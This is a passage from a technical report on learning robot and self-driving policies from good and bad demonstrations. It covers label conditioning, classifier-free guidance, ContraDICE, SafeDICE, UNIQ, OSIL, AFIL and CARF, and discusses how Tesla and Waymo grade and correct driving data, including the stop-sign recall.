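The rise from 32% to 42% could easily be due to chance, as Sala Sisó and colleagues acknowledge. The later fall to 22% is harder to explain that way. They suspect that the robot's own rollouts came to dominate the data, so the labels increasingly compared the policy with itself and the policy lost some of the variety in the demonstrations. They suggest keeping a fixed share of demonstrations in every round. Their robot also shifts its feet and sways, so it seldom sees the same view twice, which makes the value estimates noisier than for arms bolted to a table. The times fell in both rounds, including the one in which reliability dropped, which is consistent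 with a label that rewards finishing sooner.

The last column shows that the policies trained with RECAP stopped after one bag, whereas the original policy could turn back and fetch another. A bag on the shelf marks the end of a successful attempt, so the value function rates that moment highly and the poses on the way back lower. Turning back therefore gets the label "negative", and the robot no longer does it when its policy is conditioned on the positive label. The team had to send the robot back to its starting pose with a separate command.

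For the drink robot, the same fault could leave the arm in front of the person once the mug is on the table, because drawing it back earns no reward. A reward that stops at the end of the task gives no useful information about later movements, but the threshold still labels them, so the withdrawal would be labelled bad without anyone intending it.

### Exaggerating the good label

A conditioned policy can do more than imitate the positive examples. Because training sometimes leaves the label out, the network can predict a movement both with the label and without it, and the difference between the two shows what the label changes. Classifier-free guidance, a technique that Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced for image generators, exaggerates this difference:

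guided prediction = unlabelled + g × (labelled − unlabelled)

At g = 0 the label has no effect, and at g = 1 the robot follows the labelled policy. Above 1 it goes further in the same direction. VLAs such as π*0.6 and π0.7 generate a movement by gradually refining random noise, and guidance applies this formula at each refinement step. For a choice between separate actions, the corresponding policy is

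π(a | o) = π_ref(a | o) × [π(a | o, good) / π_ref(a | o)]ᵍ / Z(o)

In the grip example, asking for "good" raised the probability of the body grip from 30% to 47%. With g = 2 it rises to 62%, because that grip was more common among the good recordings than in the data overall. Amin and colleagues cite a theorem that a policy of this form earns at least as much expected reward as the reference policy. The theorem holds only if the advantages are accurate, and it covers only what the reward measures.

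Exaggeration becomes a problem when the label is correlated with something else, such as speed. Suppose the unlabelled policy carries the mug at about 20 centimetres per second and the positive one at about 25, because faster attempts got better labels. If the two predictions are bell curves of equal width, g = 2.5 produces a typical speed of 32.5 centimetres per second. The good recordings may contain few movements that fast, and a full mug may spill at that speed.

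Amin and colleagues report this effect on their robots, where high guidance settings pushed movements toward the edge of what the policy had learned and could make them "overly aggressive". They give no measurements of how often this happened or how hard the robots moved. Because of this effect, they control the policy mainly through the threshold and add guidance, with g between 1.5 and 2.5, only where it is useful. A stricter threshold also steers the policy toward better behaviour, but the policy still imitates movements that are in the data. Ai and colleagues apply guidance to the speed, quality and mistake labels, with settings of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2. As printed, their formula adds the difference to the labelled prediction instead of the unlabelled one, so these settings would correspond to g between 2.3 and 3.2.

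The same arithmetic works when a bad example replaces the missing label. *Failing Forward* (2026) generates the actions a failing policy would take and steers the robot's movements away from them.

### The bad behaviour stays in the policy

A conditioned policy is trained to imitate its bad recordings as closely as its good ones. In the grip example, the recordings show the clumsy rim grip 10% of the time, but a policy asked for "bad" behaviour uses it 23% of the time. Conditioning concentrates the clumsy grips under one label, so changing one word in the input makes the policy use them more often. A filtered policy can't be switched this way, because it never trained on the bad recordings.

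The wrong label could reach the robot through a software fault or through someone with access to its text input. A missing label is a milder problem because the policy then behaves like the whole dataset, including the rim grips. The risk grows as VLAs get better at following their input. Ai and colleagues show that π0.7 can follow an instruction to put dishes in the trash even though its data always show the opposite. A folding robot would at worst crumple a shirt, but a network trained on bad recordings of hot drinks passing over people's laps has learned to do something that could injure someone.

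Nobody appears to have measured how much harmful behaviour a robot policy retains when given the bad label. Amin and colleagues, Ai and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Sala Sisó and colleagues report results from robots asked for good behaviour. Wang and colleagues show that changing the label changes the predicted movement, but they never let a robot act on the negative label. Comparing success rates under the two labels, which is easy to do in simulation, would show whether the policy distinguishes between them. It would not show how the robot fails, because an arm that stalls until time runs out gets the same score as one that pours tea on somebody.

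It would be just as useful to know how often the bad behaviour appears when the label is "good". *ALIGN*'s results suggest that text labels sometimes have only a weak effect, in which case the positive label gives little protection and the negative one adds little danger. Feeding the label into every layer strengthens the policy's response to both. A developer who does this so that the positive label keeps a robot away from people's laps therefore also makes the policy respond more strongly to a wrong label.

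## Pushing the policy away from bad examples

Filtering and conditioning both lead a policy to take each action about as often as it appears in the good recordings. How often the action appears in the bad recordings makes no difference unless guidance exaggerates the label. Other methods use this information by training on undesirable demonstrations, which are recordings included so that the policy learns to avoid what they show.

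In 2011 Daniel Grollman and Aude Billard taught a robot arm by using failed motions as negative examples. In 2016 Kyriacos Shiarlis, João Messias and Shimon Whiteson used failures in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour. Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, note that failures make this inference less ambiguous. Suppose the arm moves slowly and goes around the chair in every good recording of it serving the drink. A reward for slowness explains these recordings as well as a reward for the route does. If somebody then labels another slow recording a failure because the arm crossed the person's lap, slowness alone no longer explains the labels.

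### Subtracting the bad recordings

The most direct approach adds up log π(a | o) over the good recordings, as in behaviour cloning, and subtracts the same sum over the bad ones. The subtracted sum has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a bad action from 0.1 to 0.01 improves the objective by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 0.0001 to 0.00001, although by then the robot almost never takes that action. Training can therefore keep lowering the probability indefinitely, and because one network produces all the movements, this can damage the good ones too. *CARF* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the same instability in policies that generate movements by refining noise, where training can always improve the objective by increasing the prediction error on bad recordings.

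Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, proposed a method called ContraDICE that keeps the subtraction under control. It works with d(o, a), the share of all the robot's steps in which situation o and action a occur together, and compares it with the same shares in the good and bad recordings. Training looks for the policy that minimises

KL(d ‖ d_good) − α KL(d ‖ d_bad)

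This draws the robot toward the good recordings and pushes it away from the bad ones, and α sets the strength of the push.

In a single situation, d is just the policy π(a). If g(a) and b(a) are the shares of each action in the good and bad sets, the objective can be rearranged as

(1 − α) Σ π(a) log π(a) − Σ π(a) [log g(a) − α log b(a)]

The second sum is linear in π. The first is convex, or bowl-shaped, as long as 1 − α is positive, so for any α below 1 the objective has a single lowest point, which training can find by going downhill. At α = 1 the objective becomes linear. It is still convex, but the best policy then always takes the action with the highest ratio of g to b. Above 1 the objective is concave, and training can settle on a different action depending on where it starts. Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective is also convex for whole tasks when α is at most 1. They also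 tried values of 1 and above with a modified objective, which performed poorly.

### An action missing from the bad set

As in the derivation for the KL penalty, the derivative must be the same for every action at the lowest point:

(1 − α) [log π(a) + 1] − log g(a) + α log b(a) = constant

Solving for π gives

π(a) = [g(a) / b(a)^α]^(1 / (1 − α)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At α = 0.5 the expression before dividing by Z is simply g(a)² / b(a).

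In an invented example, a robot can serve the drink in four ways. In most of the bad set's recordings, the mug crosses the person's lap, but like most bad recordings, these also contain some acceptable movements.

| Path of the mug | Share of good set | Share of bad set | g² / b | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the chair | 0.69 | 0.10 | 4.761 | 0.80 |
| Close past the shoulder | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.208 | 0.03 |
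| Across the lap | 0.05 | 0.5999 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Over the head | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.000 | 0.17 |

The formula cuts the lap movement from 5% to less than 0.1%, as the designer wanted. But it also raises carrying a hot drink over somebody's head from 1% to 17%. An operator occasionally did this by mistake in the good set, and nobody thought to record it as a fault. Its share of the good set is 100 times its share of the bad set, compared with about 7 times for the path around the chair, so the formula treats it as the most distinctively good of the four actions.

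A bad set contains the faults that somebody noticed and recorded, so an action can be missing from it because it is harmless or because nobody thought of it. The formula treats both kinds of absence as evidence that the action is good, and the effect grows quickly with α. In the same example, the probability of carrying the mug over the head rises from 2% at α = 0.2 to 99.8% at α = 0.8. Hoang and colleagues used values of α from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the task.

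Fixing the example takes very little data once somebody spots the problem. If one bad recording in a hundred shows the mug going over the head instead of the lap, the probability at α = 0.5 falls from 17% to 0.2%.

### ContraDICE in practice

The 17% illustrates the formula, and a robot trained with the full method would behave somewhat differently. ContraDICE also uses a large set of unlabelled recordings, which it pools with the good ones. If u is the share of a situation and action in this pool, the objective can be written as

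(1 − α) KL(d ‖ u) − E[log (d_good / u) − α log (d_bad / u)]

where E is the average over the robot's own steps. This is the trade-off between reward and closeness to a reference policy from earlier in this report, with the pool as the reference, the bracket as the reward and 1 − α in place of β. Raising α therefore does two things at once, as it strengthens the push away from the bad set and loosens the tie to the recordings.

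In the exact solution u cancels out, but training uses three approximations that bring it back in. First, two classifiers estimate the ratios in the bracket, one by learning to tell good steps from the pool and the other by learning to tell bad steps from it. A classifier tends to score similar movements alike, so a bad example of a path across the lap might also worsen the score of a path over the head. Second, the training objective replaces an exponential with a straight line that never exceeds it, because the exponential made training unstable. When Hoang and colleagues kept the exponential and capped its input instead, performance dropped and some tasks failed completely. Third, a variant of advantage-weighted regression trains the policy on the pool, with weights of exp(Q / β). The policy can only copy movements that the pool contains, and the bad set affects it only through these weights.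 These steps may reduce the problem with missing faults, but none makes the method treat a missing fault as unknown.

The tests covered 18 simulated datasets for walking robots, a robot hand and a kitchen arm. Each had one good run, 10 or 25 bad runs and a large unlabelled set. ContraDICE averaged 94.1 on a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is an expert, compared with 78.8 without the bad runs. The bad runs helped most where the method scored poorly without them. For example, they raised the score from 34.5 to 92.1 on one version of a task in which the hand moves a ball.

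In these tests, "bad" meant poor performance, such as random movement, not unsafe conduct. The bad runs came from the same source as the poor runs in the unlabelled set, so they fairly represented the faults the policy had to avoid. The tests included no faults that were missing from the bad runs. Hoang and colleagues also found that three to five good runs were enough without any bad ones, and estimate that two to five bad runs help about as much as one good run. A developer who can easily record four more good demonstrations may therefore gain little from collecting failures for this method.

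### Bad recordings without a good set

Sometimes nobody has labelled any good recordings. For example, a company with thousands of hours of driving recordings may know which drivers ran a red light but not have checked the rest. Three methods learn from a small set of bad recordings and a large unlabelled set. They differ mainly in what they assume about the unlabelled recordings.

Youngsoo Jang and colleagues introduced SafeDICE in 2023. Judging by the algorithm as Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, restate it, the behaviour it tries to imitate is

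(unlabelled share − k × bad share) / (1 − k)

for each situation and action, where k is the share of the unlabelled data assumed to be bad. Suppose the mug crosses the lap in 30% of the unlabelled recordings and 60% of the bad ones, and k is 0.5. The subtraction then leaves exactly 0. A path over the head that makes up 1% of the unlabelled recordings and none of the bad ones rises to 2%. Subtraction can at most double an action's share at this setting, so it is much gentler than ContraDICE's division when the bad set misses something. But it works only if the unlabelled recordings divide cleanly into safe ones and ones that resemble the bad set. Burnwal and colleagues object that real recordings show every degree of carelessness in between.

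Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, object that the behaviour left after the subtraction may not be worth imitating. UNIQ instead learns a reward that is low on the bad recordings and high elsewhere, and looks for a policy as far from the bad set as possible. The final policy again comes from weighted cloning on the unlabelled recordings. The tests used simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons, with a safety cost for running into hazards. These are the results on the easiest version of each task, as return / safety cost:

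| Task | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 26.8 / 42.7 | 26.6 / 36.3 | 20.7 / 23.5 |
| Car, goals | 32.0 / 43.4 | 29.8 / 36.4 | 21.0 / 15.4 |
| Point robot, buttons | 25.9 / 92.9 | 23.0 / 66.5 | 8.8 / 12.2 |
| Car, buttons | 14.1 / 132.3 | 11.8 / 116.2 | 2.3 / 35.9 |

UNIQ had the lowest cost every time, but its return on the button tasks was also much lower. The paper attributes this to most of the high-return actions being in the bad set, so avoiding them left little else to do. On the car's button task, UNIQ's cost per unit of return was higher than SafeDICE's, at about 16 compared with 10. A safety cost is hard to interpret without the return beside it, because a robot can also keep its cost low by doing little of its task.

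UNIQ's cost on the point robot's button task rose from 12.2 to 55.5 between the easiest and hardest mixtures of unlabelled recordings, although in theory its result does not depend on their quality. This is probably because the policy still copies its movements from those recordings.

OSIL, the method from Burnwal and colleagues, assumes that all the recordings earn a high return but vary in how safe they are. It first trains a cost model on pairs of runs, using the same statistical model as for human comparisons, so that a bad run should usually get a higher total cost than an unlabelled one. Some of these pairs will be the wrong way round, because the unlabelled set contains unsafe runs too, but on average the order is right. Training then minimises

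−Σ log π(a | o) + w × expected total cost

The first term is ordinary cloning of the unlabelled recordings, which keeps the robot able to do its task. The weight w increases when the policy's actions appear to have a higher cost than the recorded ones. The cost of a step always lies between 0 and 1, so an action missing from the bad set can at best look as harmless as a safe one. Unlike the ContraDICE formula, this method gives the action no extra credit for being missing, although the robot may still copy it.

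| Method | Labelled good | Labelled bad | Assumption about the unlabelled recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDICE | None | A few runs | Each run is either safe or like the bad set |
| UNIQ | None | A few runs | In theory, any quality will do |
| OSIL | None | A few successful but unsafe runs | All earn a high return, with any degree of safety |
| ContraDICE | One run or more | A few runs | Some show good behaviour |

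Burnwal and colleagues report that, across six simulated tasks, OSIL beat the best competing method on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8 without sacrificing return. In several tasks it was about as safe as a method that had access to the true costs and rewards. SafeDICE did little better than plain cloning on most tasks, as one would expect when its assumption about the data fails. Burnwal and colleagues did not compare OSIL with UNIQ. They also acknowledge that a robot may not learn to avoid a fault that is missing from the data.

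### Steering away from failure as the robot moves

When a policy generates a movement by refining random noise, a second network trained on bad examples can influence each step of the refinement. *Failing Forward* does this with AFIL (Adaptive Failure-Informed Learning), which gives the VLA two separate networks for generating movement, one trained only on successes and the other only on failures. Because both use the same network for images and language, the second generator adds about 13% to the size of the model. The failures come from the robot's own rollouts, so nobody has to decide in advance what can go wrong.

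At each refinement step, the robot uses

guided prediction = success prediction − λ × failure prediction

λ = s (1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two predictions and s is a fixed strength. When the robot first reaches for the mug, successful and failed attempts look much the same, so the angle is close to 0 and there is almost no push. If the failure generator then predicts that the gripper will open too early, the predictions diverge and λ grows.

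The average results on five simulated tasks, with 150 attempts per task, separate the effect of the push from the effect of extra training data:

| Training and steering | Average success |
|---|---|
| Successful recordings only | 56% |
| Successes and corrected failures | 70% |
| The same, with a fixed push away from failure | 74% |
| The same, with a push that depends on the angle | 80% |

A motion planner produced the corrected failures by finding a successful way to continue from a failed attempt. These corrected failures raised success by 14 points and steering away from failure added 10, so showing the robot how to recover helped at least as much as showing it what to avoid. In a test with a physical arm picking up a yellow cube, the same trained model succeeded in 25 of 50 attempts without steering and 46 of 50 with it.

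Pushing too hard removes the benefit. The robot stacked cubes successfully 84.7% of the time at s = 1, compared with 76.7% with no push and 76.0% at s = 5. With a fixed λ, 0.05 worked best, and at 0.2 the robot did slightly worse than with no push on both tasks tested. A single generator trained on both kinds of recording, with the outcome written in the instruction, averaged only 66% with the same push. The team suggests that keeping the failures in a separate generator prevents them from altering the one that produces good movements.

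Steering away from a failure doesn't guarantee that the robot steers toward something good. If the success generator predicts straight ahead and the failure generator predicts left, the angle between them is 90 degrees, and with s = 1 the guided prediction goes ahead and equally far to the right. Neither generator predicted a move to the right, and there might be a person there. AFIL's failure data also covers only the mistakes the robot happened to make. When the team classified the first fault in failed attempts, 63% were failed grasps and only 0.2% were objects dropped on the way. A failure generator trained on such data would learn very little about dropping objects.

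### Copying one part of a failure and avoiding another

If an operator carries the mug safely across the room and then tips it over while putting it down, most of the recording is worth copying. Pushing the policy away from the whole recording would also push it away from the safe carry.

CARF (Contrastive Attraction–Repulsion of Failure-guided Flow Matching) scores each short stretch of a failed recording by how much progress it makes. The scorer learns from successful demonstrations, which the method divides into subtasks wherever the gripper opens or closes. Predicted progress rises mostly toward the end of each subtask. To give the scorer examples of failure, Zhao and colleagues also change the gripper's state at random moments in successful recordings and set progress to 0 from then on. CARF then trains the policy to copy high-scoring stretches of real failures and avoid low-scoring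 ones. It leaves out stretches with scores in between, which are ambiguous.

To stop the push from growing without limit, CARF minimises

error on successes + 0.05 × E_useful + 0.01 × max(0, E_useful − E_bad)

where E_useful is the policy's prediction error on the useful stretches and E_bad is its error on the bad ones. In the last term, training treats E_useful as a fixed number. If E_useful is 0.3 and E_bad is 0.1, the policy predicts the bad movements too well, and training pushes it away from them. Once E_bad reaches 0.3, the last term is 0 and the push stops.

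The first two tasks in the table are simulated, with 100 attempts each, and the other two use a real robot, with 20 attempts each.

| Training data and method | Lifting a block | Storing groceries | Hanging a mug | Cooking sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning successes only | 38% | 23% | 50% | 55% |
| Cloning everything | 32% | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Copying useful stretches only | 39% | 21% | 70% | – |
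| Avoiding bad stretches only | 43% | 26% | 60% | – |
| CARF (both) | 48% | 28% | 85% | 70% |

Cloning the failures along with the successes hurt performance in every task. In simulation, most of CARF's gain came from avoiding the bad stretches, while in the real mug task, learning from the useful stretches helped more. This is probably because the simulated robot carried on after failing, whereas the human operators stopped as soon as they saw that an attempt had failed, so the real failures consisted mostly of movements that were still going well. With 20 attempts per method, the mug result of 17 successes against 10 is fairly convincing, but the cooking result of 14 against 11 is less so.

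Like VLAC, CARF's scorer measures progress toward finishing the task, so it can also count a harmful movement as useful.

In *TRACK-AND-COMPLETE*, Idrees and Choi (2026) keep the useful part of a failure and do not use the rest as a negative example. They start from a single internet video of a person failing at a task, such as jumping onto a box or walking along a log. A vision-language model estimates when the attempt went wrong, infers the person's goal and writes a reward for achieving it. A simulated humanoid robot also earns reward for following the person's movements at the start, but this reward fades out before the mistake. The reward for finishing the task applies throughout.

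Success rates on the six tasks ranged from 42% for a backflip to 100% for walking along the log and kicking a football into a goal. With the task reward alone, success was 0% on all six, although the robot almost always survived the attempt. The start of a failed attempt can therefore solve part of the exploration problem that makes learning from reward slow. However, Idrees and Choi chose videos with a useful beginning, and many failed attempts go wrong from the first movement.

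### Which failures are worth training on

Miyamoto and colleagues tested which failures help, using 50 successful and 50 failed demonstrations of a simulated arm lifting a cube. Training an ordinary imitation policy on all the failures as well as the successes barely changed its success rate, from 71.0% to 71.6%. They then gave each demonstration its own small set of learned numbers that change which parts of the input the network attends to, and trained the network to attend differently in successes and failures. When the robot runs, it uses the numbers from the successful demonstration whose first image looks most like the current scene. This raised success to 77.8%, and about 3 points of the gain came from adding the numbers without using any failures.

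A small selection of failures worked at least as well as all 50. The policy succeeded 79.4% of the time with the 10 failures most similar to successes, as measured by the network's attention, and 71.8% with the 10 least similar. A near miss differs from a success in only a few details, so comparing the two shows which details matter. For example, a recording in which the robot misses the handle by a centimetre is more useful for learning where to grip than one in which it moves away from the handle entirely. However, these results come from one simple task, and the 10 failures in the middle of the ranking worked about as well as the nearest misses, at 78.6%.

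The faults in a bad set also need to be of the same kind. OSIL still worked, and beat its competitors, when Burnwal and colleagues replaced a fifth of the unsafe runs in its bad set with ordinary ones. But none of the methods they tested learned to be safe in two navigation tasks where the bad set mixed unsafe runs with runs that merely achieved little. A robot can achieve little in many ways, such as standing still, going in circles or heading the wrong way, and a small bad set can't cover all of these and the unsafe behaviour too. Someone who wants the drink robot to stay away from people's laps should therefore keep recordings of it crossing laps separate from recordings of it merely failing to pick up the mug.

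## Driving conduct learned from graded human driving

Self-driving cars are the most widely deployed robots that have learned from recordings of people. About 2.9 million Teslas have had some version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drives while a person supervises, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Recordings of driving show how people get to their destination and how they treat everyone else on the road, including the ways they routinely break the law.

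### Choosing clips by a five-star standard

For years, Tesla's engineers wrote FSD's driving rules by hand. *Cars that learn from humans* (Isaacson, 2023) describes how the engineer Dhaval Shroff and his colleagues instead trained a neural network to choose the car's path by imitating Tesla's customers. The account is part of a biography of Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Staff, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched video from customers' cars and graded the driving. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and the team trained the network on the clips that met this standard. Shroff said this would make the car drive better than the average person.

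This is filtering by human grades on a very large scale. The network did not work well until it had trained on a million clips, and it became really good at about 1.5 million. Isaacson writes that the project had analysed 10 million frames of video by early 2023, while the news site Teslarati says 10 million clips. Clips seems more likely, because 10 million frames spread over 1.5 million clips would be fewer than seven frames per clip, or about a fifth of a second of video. Isaacson doesn't report how many clips the graders rejected or how often they agreed, so it is hard to judge how strict the filter was.

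The choice of standard matters as much as its strictness. Uber's star ratings come from passengers, so they don't include the view of a cyclist whom the car passes too closely. A grader who imagines the passenger's view will probably favour smooth braking and a prompt arrival. Even passengers may not want a self-driving car to copy good human driving. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues which suggests that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

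Graders also have to decide how to treat drivers who break a rule for a good reason. Shroff showed Musk a demonstration on a road littered with trash cans and fallen traffic cones, in which the car steered around the obstacles, crossing lane lines when necessary. If graders rejected every clip that contains a traffic offence, they would remove the recordings that teach the car to do this. But if they accept any offence that looks sensible, they will also accept one that nearly everybody commits.

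### The stop sign

In the United States, a driver must come to a complete stop at a stop sign even if the road is empty. In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a drive with version 12 of FSD, in which the network had replaced nearly all the handwritten rules. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software, said on the drive that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. The figure comes from Tesla's own data and depends on how still a car must be to count as stopped. Even if the true share were ten times higher, a network that copied these drivers accurately would break the law at almost every stop sign.

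Grading would help only if the graders treated a slow roll as a fault, which an Uber passenger might not. Even then, if Tesla's figure is right, they would have to look through about 200,000 approaches to find 1,000 full stops. Many of those drivers probably stopped because another car was crossing, so the clips might still include few full stops at empty intersections.

The same shortage is a problem when weighting the clips. Raising the share of full stops from 0.5% to 99% requires giving each full stop about 19,700 times the weight of each rolling stop. In advantage-weighted regression, where the weight is exp(A / β), the advantage of stopping over rolling would have to be nearly 10β. Rolling through an empty intersection saves time and usually does no harm, so the drive itself would not produce such a large advantage, and somebody would have to add it deliberately.

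Musk said that Tesla had trained the car to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Kothari doesn't explain in his report how Tesla did this. On the same drive, the car slowed at one stop sign, rolled over the painted line and carried on, so the training had evidently not eliminated its habit of rolling through stop signs.

### The rolling stop that Tesla programmed

Tesla recalled cars in 2022 for rolling through stop signs, which the company had designed them to do and they had not learned from human drivers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted, describes the function, released in October 2020. It let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the owner had enabled it, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of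 30 miles per hour or less. Owners got the function by choosing a driving mode called "Assertive", according to Motor Authority.

The recall covered 53,822 cars. Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022) reports that Tesla knew of no crashes connected with the function and that Musk wrote "there were no safety issues". According to the recall report, entering an intersection without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

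Because engineers had written the function, they could disable it with a software update, and the regulator could discuss its exact conditions with them. A behavior copied from a million clips is harder to remove, because the developer has to change the data or the reward, retrain the network and check that nothing else got worse. The network may also roll through intersections under conditions that nobody has written down.

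In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD, and Fortune (2023) lists incomplete stops among the reasons. NHTSA had found "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws" in its tests, according to Michigan Public (2023). The recall came before version 12, so it is weak evidence about the effects of imitation.

### Waymo's penalty for getting too close

Grading can only select good driving that somebody has recorded, and recordings contain few good responses to an imminent crash. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, addressed this at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, by adding a reward to behaviour cloning. Their algorithm, BC-SAC, looks for the policy that maximises

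expected total reward + λ × average log π(a | o) over the human recordings

which combines the two signals in the same way as DAPG. The reward is the sum of two terms, with distances in metres:

collision term = min(distance to the nearest vehicle − 1, 0)
road term = −1 − (distance past the road edge), limited to between −2 and 0

The distance past the edge is negative while the car is on the road. Passing 40 centimetres from a parked van reduces the reward by 0.6 at that step, and passing at a metre or more does not reduce it. Both terms are 0 for a car that rolls through a stop sign at an empty intersection. Lu and colleagues deliberately kept the reward simple and relied on imitation for everything else that makes driving good, including obeying traffic rules.

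The recordings covered more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. The team identified the difficult segments with a classifier that predicts whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss when driving the segment in simulation. It learned from about 5,600 positive and 80,000 negative examples labelled by people. All four policies below trained on the most difficult 10% of segments. MGAIL is a relative of GAIL that also trains in simulation. A policy fails if the car collides with something or leaves the road.

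| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of segments, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods. Over all segments it did slightly worse than MGAIL, but the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. The full set came from a different dataset than the ranked segments, which may explain why some methods failed more often on it than on the hardest 10%. The reward therefore helped mainly where good demonstrations were scarce.

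The car also covered less ground, because the reward did not encourage it to drive faster. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large effect on safety, but a large one made the driving worse. When trained without imitation, the policy swerved and accelerated abruptly. In one example, it slowed down in an intersection and another car hit it from behind.

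Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method by type. BC-SAC clipped other objects in 8 cases and left the road in 2, compared with 16 and 8 for MGAIL. But seven of BC-SAC's failures came from entering the wrong lane or merging badly, and MGAIL had none of these. This is probably because the reward penalises closeness to other vehicles but not crossing into their lane, so practice can weaken a rule that the policy learned from people. In another 15 of BC-SAC's failures, a simulated car ran into the policy's car. The simulated cars replayed recorded movements and couldn't brake, so some of these crashes might not happen on a real road.

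Both the training and the test defined bad outcomes in terms of collisions. The analysis counted running a red light only if it led to a collision, and the classifier ranked segments by the risk of a crash. Segments where the only temptation is to break the law without risking a crash would count as easy, so training on the hardest 10% would mostly leave them out.

### Critics that send bad driving back for retraining

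Waymo has since automated much of the grading. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two training loops around a model called the Critic. In the first, the driving policy is trained in simulation with rewards and penalties. In the second, the Critic searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates a better way to handle each event, adds it to the training data and retrains the policy. The Critic checks in simulation whether the fault is gone. Waymo puts the new version on the road only after a safety review.

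Waymo once relied mainly on recordings of people driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds them, so human demonstrators supply a shrinking share of the data. The policy therefore probably learns the company's idea of good driving increasingly through the Critic and the reward. Waymo writes that it trains the driving model to be safe, comfortable and compliant, but it does not publish how it weighs these against each other. An abstract for a May 2026 talk at the Embedded Vision Summit describes the Critic as measuring performance against safety requirements. It is unclear whether the Critic also flags a car that is merely rude, for example one that keeps edging toward people on a crosswalk.

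The policy, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one large model. If that model misreads a police officer's hand signal, the car may ignore the officer and the Critic may find nothing wrong with the recording. As a partial safeguard, a separate system on Waymo's cars checks each planned path. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that relying on a single end-to-end network is risky because even the best models "still hallucinate". A separate check could also enforce a full stop at every stop sign, even if people rarely make one, but Waymo's post doesn't list the rules its system checks.

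Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, based on over 100 million driverless miles. Axios put the total at 200 million miles by August 2026. The crash record is strong evidence that the whole system is safe, but it can't show how much the Critic contributed, because the cars also differ from human drivers in their sensors, maps and operating areas.

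Simulation also lets developers choose rare situations instead of waiting for them. Waymo's post introducing its World Model (2026) shows a simulation that begins with a real event and continues with generated camera and lidar images as the car evades a vehicle going the wrong way. According to Merritt's summary of a talk by Elluswamy, Tesla also has a learned simulator, which it uses for reinforcement learning. Tesla can insert a pedestrian or a car that cuts in, and it replays past failures to test new versions. The newsletter kashyap7x describes a research system similarly trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on generated near misses. The system drove 200 kilometres in Shanghai without a person taking over, but that distance is too short to measure how it handles rare events.

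Tesla's release notes for FSD version 14.3, which came out in April 2026, mention reinforcement learning three times. In the notes, reproduced in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, Tesla says it improved the handling of small animals by training on harder examples and "adding rewards for better proactive safety". Tesla says it also improved how the car stops for yellow lights, using difficult examples from customers' cars. The notes don't give the size of any reward, although the size determines how the car behaves.

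In an invented example, a car receives a penalty of 1 for the discomfort of braking hard at a yellow light, and a penalty of c for entering the intersection after the light turns red. If the car estimates a probability p that the light will turn red before it enters, it should brake whenever p × c is greater than 1. With c = 5 it brakes once the probability passes 20%, and with c = 20 once it passes 5%. The higher penalty makes the car run fewer red lights but throw its passengers forward more often. A set of graded clips contains a similar trade-off without anyone having to write down a value for c.

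### When drivers correct the car

Musk also gave Tesla's team a single measure of success, the number of miles a car drives before a person intervenes. Isaacson describes large screens in the office that showed this number in real time, and a gong that engineers struck when they fixed a cause of interventions. Drivers intervene when the car alarms or annoys them, so the measure mostly misses faults they share. If only one driver in 200 stops completely at stop signs, few will take over because the car rolled through one.

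Some corrections push the car away from the law. On a test drive in April 2023, Musk tapped the accelerator when he thought the car was too deferential at a four-way stop. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that version 15 of FSD, which began reaching customers in November 2026, can slow down for a speed camera but remembers the driver's preference if the driver overrides it twice at the same camera. The driver may only be correcting needless braking, but an override made in order to speed looks the same in the data.

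Tesla says that version 15 is 25 times better on critical interventions, but Nedelea points out that the company gives no starting figure. Even with that figure, readers could learn little from the comparison about whether the car drives lawfully.

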